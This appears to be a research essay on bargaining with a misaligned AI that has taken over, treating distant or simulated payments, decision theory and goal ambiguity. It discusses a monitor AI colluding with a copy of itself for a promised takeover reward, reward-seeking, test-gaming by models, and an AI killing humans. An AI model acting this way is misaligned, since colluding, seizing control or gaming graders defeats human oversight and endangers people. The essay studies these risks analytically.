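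In Mallen's example of a remote incentive, an AI monitors another copy of itself. The copy could argue that if the monitor lets its attack through, it will take over the world and reward the monitor. The new ruler could easily give this reward, so the monitor might expect it even if nobody promised it. Mallen is unsure how worried people should be. The monitor may be too short-sighted to care about a reward that arrives long after its work is done. He suggests that developers could also delete the record of each monitoring run, so that nobody could go back and reward that exact run.

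Deleting the record fully protects the developers only if the monitor cares about getting a high reward for that one run and no others, since it could no longer get that reward. If it also values rewards for similar runs, it could still expect the ruler to recreate something close enough. Mallen acknowledges that a powerful AI might have ways to reward the monitor that take more resources.

He also mentions a speculation by Carlsmith about an AI that cares only about its present episode. Such an AI might come to believe that a future AI has already taken over and is simulating it to reward it for helping with the takeover. Even a very short-sighted AI could want this reward, because it would arrive within the episode. Matolcsi's offer comes from a different source and sets the opposite condition, but an AI that responds to simulated rewards could respond to either offer, so this trait is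 not necessarily good for humanity.

Some reward-seekers might always act as if they were in training, however strong the evidence against it. Such an AI would do better in training than one that tried less hard whenever it wrongly thought nobody was scoring it. Mallen expects it to imagine the most likely way it could still be in training, based on its past experience. It would probably think of its ordinary developers rather than a distant civilisation, and it might spare humans because it expected the developers to reward that.

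Other reward-seekers would give more weight to their remaining motives once they believed training was over. Mallen also thinks "reward" is a poor guide in very unfamiliar situations, such as when an AI controls its own reward process or could take control of other stars. If the AI reflects on its aims, a small concern for the long term could come to dominate, because a desire for immediate reward gives the AI less reason to preserve that desire. An AI that has just taken over is in this situation. Its w might then depend on a minor motive that today's measurements of reward-seeking were not designed to find.

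Mallen discusses an "honest test" in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that wanted only reward should accept, even knowing that the developers would then refuse to deploy it, while one that wanted deployment should decline. But a reward-seeker might also decline because it expected the developers to interrupt it and train it to behave differently. A test that offered an AI distant planets would have the same weakness.

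### Choices as evidence

A payer that the AI can never meet can influence it only if the AI treats its own choice as evidence about what the payer will do, as an agent does under evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes. Researchers can test which theory a model follows by having it play a game against something similar to itself.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, and repeated each case ten times. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the much older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models always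 defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of runs at 80% similarity, but stopped cooperating at higher levels.

Some of the models treated the score as the probability p that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose both players get 1 point if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. If the other player matches with probability p and otherwise defects, cooperating is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average and defecting is worth 0, so cooperating is better when p is above 50%. If the other player otherwise makes the opposite choice, defecting is worth 2(1 − p) on average, and the threshold rises to 75%. Kundu and colleagues found models making both assumptions, but the first was more common.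 So two AIs could value a payment equally, both accept evidential reasoning, and still disagree about whether to take the offer.

The models' written reasoning shows that their aim in cooperating was nearly always the best result for themselves. They rarely mentioned the total for both players. The experiment is therefore evidence that some models can act on an acausal link, but it doesn't show whether they value anything in a distant place. Even the evidence about acausal links is limited, because Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores that were random noise. Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players, and a trade among many distant civilisations would involve far more.

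DTBench, a larger test of this kind of reasoning, has 537 multiple-choice questions, written mostly by Oesterheld. There are correct answers to 407 of them, and the other 130 ask for an opinion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the results. One topic is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the second box. The player should take only the closed box according to evidential decision theory, but both boxes according to causal decision theory.

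Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that more capable models tend to favour the evidential answer. But further training can change this. In an experiment described online, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 in Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. The training compared each attempt's score with its group's average, and an attempt that defected could never score below that average. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On DTBench, 24 of its opinions moved from evidential to causal and two moved the other way. A future AI trained among many competing agents could therefore reject an acausal offer that current models would accept, even if it valued what was offered just as much.

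### What models say about distant things

There is less evidence about how models value remote outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum 1 to 60 months later. It reports that GPT-4o's choices closely fit a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Larger models generally fit such a curve better than smaller ones.

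The shape of the discount curve makes a large difference over long delays. Suppose a sum that arrives in 60 months is worth half as much as the same sum now. If value halves again every 60 months after that, a sum arriving in 600 months is worth about 0.1% as much as the same sum now. On the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + n/60), where n is the delay in months, it is worth about 9%. If models treated distance in space in the same way, w would be small but above zero. However, somebody would still receive the delayed money, while from the AI's point of view nobody receives paperclips beyond the horizon. People also tend to discount hyperbolically, so the models may be repeating a pattern from human writing.

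Another online experiment used 30 scenarios based on science fiction and myth. Models chose among helping humans, reducing suffering and following the norms of a "cosmic host", Bostrom's term for the advanced civilisations or other powers that may set norms for the universe. Gemini 3 Pro put the cosmic option first 18% of the time, while two Claude Opus models did so 3% to 7% of the time. A set of principles that treated the existence of a cosmic host as 90% likely raised Gemini's figure by 17 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.6's by only 3. Principles about cooperation in general, with no mention of aliens or simulations, raised Gemini's figure by 25 points.

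Most of these figures come from only three runs of each scenario. They also measure a model's willingness to follow distant civilisations more than its concern for what happens where those civilisations live. A model could put humans first and still value people in other galaxies. The experiment suggests that a model's stated priorities about remote places depend on who trained it and on what it has just read. An AI that took over would have been trained differently and would be reasoning in very different circumstances.

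Models may also recognise such questions as tests. When Højmark and colleagues simply stated a grader's preference in the instructions, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict with users as a test and sided with the users. A reward-seeking model asked about distant paperclips might likewise give the answer it thought the grader preferred. Researchers could check by training one copy to believe that graders reward concern for distant places and another to believe the opposite. If the stated w changed with the belief, it would reflect the model's view of its grader more than its view of distant paperclips.

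## What would an AI do if it were unsure what its goal covers?

An AI that has taken over might not know whether its goal covers distant paperclips, because its training left the question open. It would still have to accept or refuse any offer. It could treat what its goal means as another uncertainty, like whether its world is a simulation.

Let r be the AI's credence in the wide reading, which leaves 1 − r for the narrow one. A nearby planet's worth of paperclips has a value of 1 on both readings. A distant planet's worth has a value of 1 on the wide reading and 0 on the narrow one, so its expected value is r. The AI therefore behaves as if it were sure of its goal and gave distant paperclips a weight w equal to r. If r is 0.1, the condition for accepting Matolcsi's ten planets, q > 1/(1 + 10w), becomes q > 50%. An offer of 100 planets would bring the threshold back down to 9%.

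With more than two readings, w is the average of their weights, with each reading counted in proportion to its probability. An AI that gives a 60% probability to the narrow reading, 30% to one that values distant paperclips at a tenth of nearby ones, and 10% to the fully wide one has a w of 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.13. Uncertainty makes a weight of exactly zero much less likely, because the AI would have to be certain that its goal excludes the payer's location. If r is one in a thousand, the payer has to offer a thousand times as much, but the trade is still possible.

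### Does a planet have the same value on both readings?

This calculation needs a common scale for the two readings. People who are unsure which moral theory is right face the same problem. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend that such people maximise "expected choiceworthiness" where they can, which means scoring each option by how good a choice it is according to each theory and weighting the scores by their credence in the theories. But two theories may not use the same unit. Multiplying all the numbers in a utility function by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks the options, so neither the wide goal nor the narrow one, taken alone, determines how its units compare with the other's.

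The natural solution is to scale the two readings so that a nearby planet has the same value on both. Another is to give both readings the same total value. If the wide reading covers a million times as many planets, each planet then has only a millionth of the value on that reading. An AI with r at 0.5 would value a distant planet at about a millionth of a nearby one, so someone offering it distant planets would need to offer about ten million to have the effect of ten nearby ones.

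For theories without a common unit, MacAskill and his co-authors propose variance voting, which rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance. Suppose the AI applies this to just two options, sparing the humans and killing them. Rescaling makes the gap between the options the same size on both readings, so the AI follows the reading it thinks more likely. Once an offer is large enough to make the trade worthwhile on the wide reading, increasing it has no effect. An AI with r at 0.1 would refuse any offer, however large.

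There is a good case for the natural scale, because both readings came from the same training on the same nearby paperclips. But that scale lets the wide reading dominate when the stakes are large. Suppose r is one in a million and somebody offers a billion planets. The offer is worth 1,000 nearby planets before the AI allows for q, so the AI may well accept it even though it thinks the offered planets are almost certainly worthless. MacAskill and colleagues discuss this problem under the name "fanaticism".

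Someone offering paperclips to a fanatical AI might welcome its fanaticism, but so would their rivals. The AI might also think there is a tiny chance that it wants staples in distant places, and a stranger with enough staples could then outbid anyone offering paperclips.

An AI could avoid this by ignoring very small probabilities. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, considers such a rule and finds that every approach has at least one of three problems. The agent gives up a sure thing for a tiny chance of something vast enough (recklessness), passes up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk (timidity), or has preferences that are inconsistent in another way. Suppose a timid AI ignores anything less likely than one in a million, and q and r are both one in 2,000. A payment has value only if the world is a simulation and the wide reading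 is right. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in four million, so the AI ignores the offer however large the payment is.

### Following the likeliest reading, or dividing the resources

The AI could also act on the reading it finds most likely and disregard the others. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* examines the moral version of this rule. An AI that followed it would behave as if w were 0 when r was 49% and as if w were 1 when r was 51%. Its behaviour would also depend on how it divided up the readings. If it gave 30% to the wide reading and 10% to each of seven narrow ones, it would act on the wide reading even though it thought some narrow reading was probably right.

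*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) argues against the rule, and Gustafsson shows that over a series of choices it can do worse by the standards of every theory the person takes seriously. The same can happen to a paperclip AI that acts on whichever reading of its goal it favours. Suppose it is about to think further about that goal, and is equally likely to end up slightly favouring either reading. If it favours the wide one, it is offered 11 distant planets for 10 nearby ones, and accepts. If it favours the narrow one, it is offered one nearby planet for 11 distant ones, and accepts that too. On either reading, it has an even chance of gaining one planet or losing ten, an average loss of 4.5. An AI that gave each reading about 50% and maximised expected value would refuse both deals and lose nothing. Gustafsson finds that variance normalisation has the same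 defect.

The AI could also divide its resources in proportion to its credence in each reading. It would use a share r of everything it controlled as the wide reading recommends, and the rest as the narrow reading recommends. This requires no common scale for comparing the two readings, and it would work very well for anyone offering the AI planets in return for sparing Earth. If r were one in a million, the share would be 20,000 of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable. The AI could take whatever it lost by sparing Earth out of that share, and it would accept an offer of ten planets whenever q was above 9%, as if it were sure of the wide reading. Matolcsi's upper limit for the loss from a year's delay is one part in a hundred million of the total, which is only 1% of the share.

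It's hard to see why a paperclip maximiser would adopt this rule, though. If it can compare its options on a common scale, it expects more paperclips from putting everything into the best one. People who divide their giving among several causes often do so because each cause has diminishing returns, or because they want to be fair to several points of view.

### When a concept comes apart

Stuart Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation takes a different approach, in which the AI notices that its goal has become ambiguous and responds. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses the example of death. People could once define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart always came with permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain. A police AI with that definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. The primer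 uses the term "model splintering" for cases like this, where the features that a concept bundled together stop occurring together. Doctors responded by redefining death as brain death, and may have to redefine it again if they learn to repair brains.

Suppose an AI is trained to make paperclips, and every paperclip in its training is within its reach and its own work. Distant paperclips offered to it later would not fit that pattern. Franklin and colleagues recommend extending a concept in a way that preserves as much of its meaning as possible, but that doesn't settle whether the AI's goal covers them. A wide reading, which includes distant paperclips, preserves the object's shape and use. A narrow reading, which excludes them, preserves the object's connection to the AI's surroundings.

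In this method, the AI first generates several extensions of the concept that fit its training, then either chooses among them cautiously or asks somebody. Armstrong and colleagues tried both options with their CoinRun agent. A "prudent" version, which maximised the average of its two hypotheses about the goal without asking anyone, got the coin in 65.42% of levels. That was almost exactly halfway between the results of the ordinary agent and the one that had a person's answer.

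Taking the average worked fairly well because the agent could often satisfy both hypotheses by picking up the coin on its way to the right-hand end. An AI deciding whether to spare humans in exchange for distant planets can't satisfy both. If it averaged the two equally, its w would be 0.5, and it would accept ten planets if q was above about 17%. The game also avoided the problem of scale, since each hypothesis rewarded the agent for reaching one thing in a level.

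Asking is not much use if nobody knows the answer. The person watching CoinRun knew the developers wanted the coin, but a misaligned AI's developers never wanted it to fill planets with paperclips, so they have no intention about distant paperclips for it to consult. The humans in its power would also have a strong motive to say that distant paperclips count, and the AI would know this. Armstrong and colleagues expect agents will eventually be able to choose between hypotheses themselves, but they leave this to later work.

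Plaut, who has written a research agenda on the subject, suggests that an agent facing unfamiliar conditions should ask for help or take a safe fallback. If the AI can't ask, it might leave the humans alive while it thinks, which is safe because it could still kill them later. Suppose q is 20% and r is 10%. Accepting now brings an expected gain of 0.2 planets and an expected loss of 0.8, so the AI should refuse. But if it could first find out which reading of its goal is right, there is a 10% chance that it would learn the wide reading is right, and the trade would then be worth 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 planets. Finding out first is therefore worth 0.12 planets on average, so the AI should wait if the delay would lose it less than that.

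The AI might lose almost nothing by delaying. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi argues that a sensible AI would want to think about simulations and acausal trade before launching probes it might lose control of, and could build its industry on Mars in the meantime. His rules also let it take as long as it needs to rewrite itself reliably, though it would have to decide what its goal covers without first becoming much more intelligent.

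Caution could also give an AI a reason to reject a payment. *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* proposes an initial penalty for any situation where the usual associations of a strong preference break down. The distance it describes is moral rather than physical, and its main example is a race of slaves who want to be slaves. An AI with this policy might accept steel paperclips in another galaxy, which are ordinary except for their location, but be wary of a host world where the word "paperclip" barely applies. Other preferences can outweigh the penalty.

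One reader of that post argued that a good maximiser should guess low in any case. If it badly overrates one of many possible situations, it will bring that situation about, but if it underrates one, it only misses an opportunity. The post's author later agreed. An AI considering thousands of possible offers would have the same reason to distrust the one that looks best, since it probably looks best partly because of an error about how far the goal extends.

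### Finding an answer or choosing one

So far we have treated r as a credence about which reading is right, which assumes there is a fact about which one is right. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty for non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes instead of describing facts. Someone might be 10% sure that an act is right, but if judging it right is only an attitude, it isn't clear what they are unsure of. An AI's goal is more like an attitude than a belief, so the difficulty may be worse for the AI.

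Researchers could investigate this by running a hundred copies of the AI and having each think about the question, starting from different considerations. If 98 of them reached the wide reading, the original network probably contained something that favoured it, and reflection would have found it. If 55 reached the wide reading and 45 the narrow one, and each copy's answer depended mostly on what it considered first, reflection would have created the answer, and an r of 0.55 would only predict the AI's choice.

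An AI that could be wrong about what its goal covers has a reason to average across the possible readings, giving each some weight in case one is mistaken. If there is no fact about what the goal covers, the AI doesn't have this reason, though it might still prefer a compromise between conflicting tendencies. A payer could use the same experiment in either case, because predicting what the AI will do requires only the proportion of copies that accept.

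### Would an AI gain by widening its goal?

If the AI can choose what its goal covers, it might consider adopting the wide goal, since distant parties would then have something to offer it. But it has to judge this plan by the goal it has now. If it is sure of the narrow reading, the plan is a pure loss, because after the change it would give up nearby planets for distant ones that it currently doesn't value.

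An AI with some credence in both readings has no reason to widen its goal either. It can already accept any offer that is worthwhile at its present w, and a wider goal would only lead it to accept offers that aren't worthwhile. If it were sure of the narrow goal but expected reflection to widen it, it would have a reason to lock in the narrow goal before reflecting. The AI that launched two copies of itself in opposite directions did have a reason to give them a wider goal, because doing so served the goal it already had.

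A wide goal also exposes an AI to outside influence. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, points out that powerful civilisations could influence a region they don't control by changing places its inhabitants care about, depending on how they expect those inhabitants to behave. He thinks humans have both moral and self-interested reasons to build AI that respects whatever norms such civilisations share. An AI with a narrow goal would also have a self-interested reason to respect those norms if it might later come within these civilisations' reach, and it could do so without changing its goal.

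### Goals built to be cheap to influence

Developers could instead give an AI a concern for distant places before anything goes wrong. Bostrom proposes this in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) as a fallback for developers who can't specify human values in time. They would build the AI to want something that distant superintelligences could provide using very few resources. Those superintelligences would provide it in return for some influence over the AI's actions, and any that were friendly to humans could use their influence to protect us.

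Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants at least one "cookie" in every Hubble volume, a region about the size of the observable universe. A cookie could be a particular one-megabyte data file. He calls this a porous value because, like a sponge, it takes up a great deal of space and leaves room for other things. The AI can make a cookie in its own volume with almost no resources, but it needs others to make them elsewhere.

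The developers would combine this with whatever main goal they had tried to give the AI. Bostrom's formula, when the main goal's utility U₁ is not negative, is

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂) + εU₂.

Here U₂ is a number from 0 to 1, such as the fraction of alien AIs that have built a cookie, γ controls how much cookies matter, and ε is a tiny number that makes cookies count even if U₁ is zero. Because cookies raise U₁ by a percentage, the developers don't need an exchange rate between cookies and whatever U₁ measures, which avoids much of the problem of scale.

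Bostrom recognises that an AI might see no point in acausal trade if its main goal has gone wrong and it wants only paperclips that it makes itself. The cookie term would give it a reason to trade. Let γ be 0.1, and suppose the AI controls 100 billion galaxies and makes paperclips in proportion to the galaxies it uses. If another 1% of alien AIs built cookies, U would rise by 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%, so the AI would give up to 100 million galaxies in exchange. Bostrom's text says a billion, ten times what his formula gives. He then assumes that the alien AIs capture 1% of the gains, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that these values have 1% of the influence within that group. Humanity would then get 100 galaxies, or 1,000 using Bostrom's figure.

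Defining U₂ is difficult. Intelligent life might exist in only one Hubble volume in 10^200, so if U₂ were the fraction of volumes with a cookie, no trade could raise it noticeably. If it were the fraction of superintelligences that build a cookie, they could gain influence by copying themselves, so Bostrom would count only those that arose independently. If too many of them built cookies, each one's share of influence might be worth less than the resources needed to build a cookie. He therefore suggests limiting the AI's interest to a catchment area, such as its nearest N counterparts. The AI might also leave others to trade for cookies that it would benefit from anyway. To prevent this, he would count only cookies built in order to trade with that AI.

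The cookie must also be something a superintelligence could guess. The human genome would not work as a way to trade only with AIs from human-like civilisations. In a small universe, nobody else would have that genome. In a universe large enough to contain it elsewhere, other species would have built AIs that want nearly every other possible genome, so any superintelligence could make one at random and find an AI that wants it.

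A data file is a better goal than a paperclip in one respect, because an AI could recognise it without knowing what the host world or a distant galaxy is made of. But Bostrom assumes programmers can write such a goal into an AI. Today's developers would have to instil it through training, and the AI could just as easily learn to want only nearby files.

Bostrom also suggests mixing several candidate goals when developers can't decide among them. If they value "duck-like" things but don't know whether that means walking like a duck or quacking like one, they could have the AI value both, and it might find something that does both well. He would prefer an AI that valued whatever "duck-like" really means and tried to find out. If an AI valued paperclips in this way, it would again have to ask whether there is an answer to find.

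### What a payer could offer instead

Someone who wants to compensate an AI but doesn't know how it reads its goal can choose compensation that counts under as many readings as possible. Simulators have three main options: give the AI matter in the host world, keep its simulated world running and add planets to it, or release the AI into the host world. The table compares these options for the four readings of a simulated AI's goal and for an AI that only wants to survive.

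| What the AI values | Matter in the host world | Its own world kept running, with more planets | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips in its own world | Only as computers to extend that world | Full value | Only if it can still act on that world |
| Paperclips at every level | Full value, if the physics allows them | Full value | Useful for making more |
| Paperclips in the world nobody is simulating | Full value, if that is the host world and its physics allows them | None | Useful for making real ones |
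| The computation that makes up a paperclip | Useful as computers | Full value, if the computation is new | Useful for running more |
| Its own survival | None in itself | Enough, if the AI keeps running too | Full value |

Suppose an AI gives 40% to the first reading, 30% to the second and 30% to the third, and thinks the host world has a 50% chance of being simulated too. It expects the host world's physics to allow paperclips. Ten planets in the host world are worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.5 nearby planets to it. Ten more planets in its own world are worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 7. If the simulators let it choose between the two after it has settled on a reading, the offer is worth 4 + 3 + 1.5 = 8.5. The credence it needs is about 18% if it is offered planets in the host world, 12.5% if it is offered planets in its own world, and about 11% if it can choose.

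So simulators can remove most of the effect of the AI's uncertainty by letting it choose its reward later. It would have to spare the humans before working out its goal, but it could collect the reward afterwards. Matolcsi comes close to this when he says the AI should expect its simulators to have found a reward that suits its values, whatever they are. The AI would still have to believe this without having seen the offer. If the reward were simulated planets, the AI would also depend on the simulators to keep the computer running for as long as it wanted the paperclips to exist.

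A civilisation beyond the cosmological horizon, permanently out of contact, can't offer any such choice. It can't add planets to the AI's surroundings, keep the AI running or release it from anything. It can only arrange matter where it is, or run computations on that matter. If it offers paperclips, they have value only on readings of the AI's goal that extend that far, so w equals r. If r is low, the civilisation can compensate only by making more paperclips.
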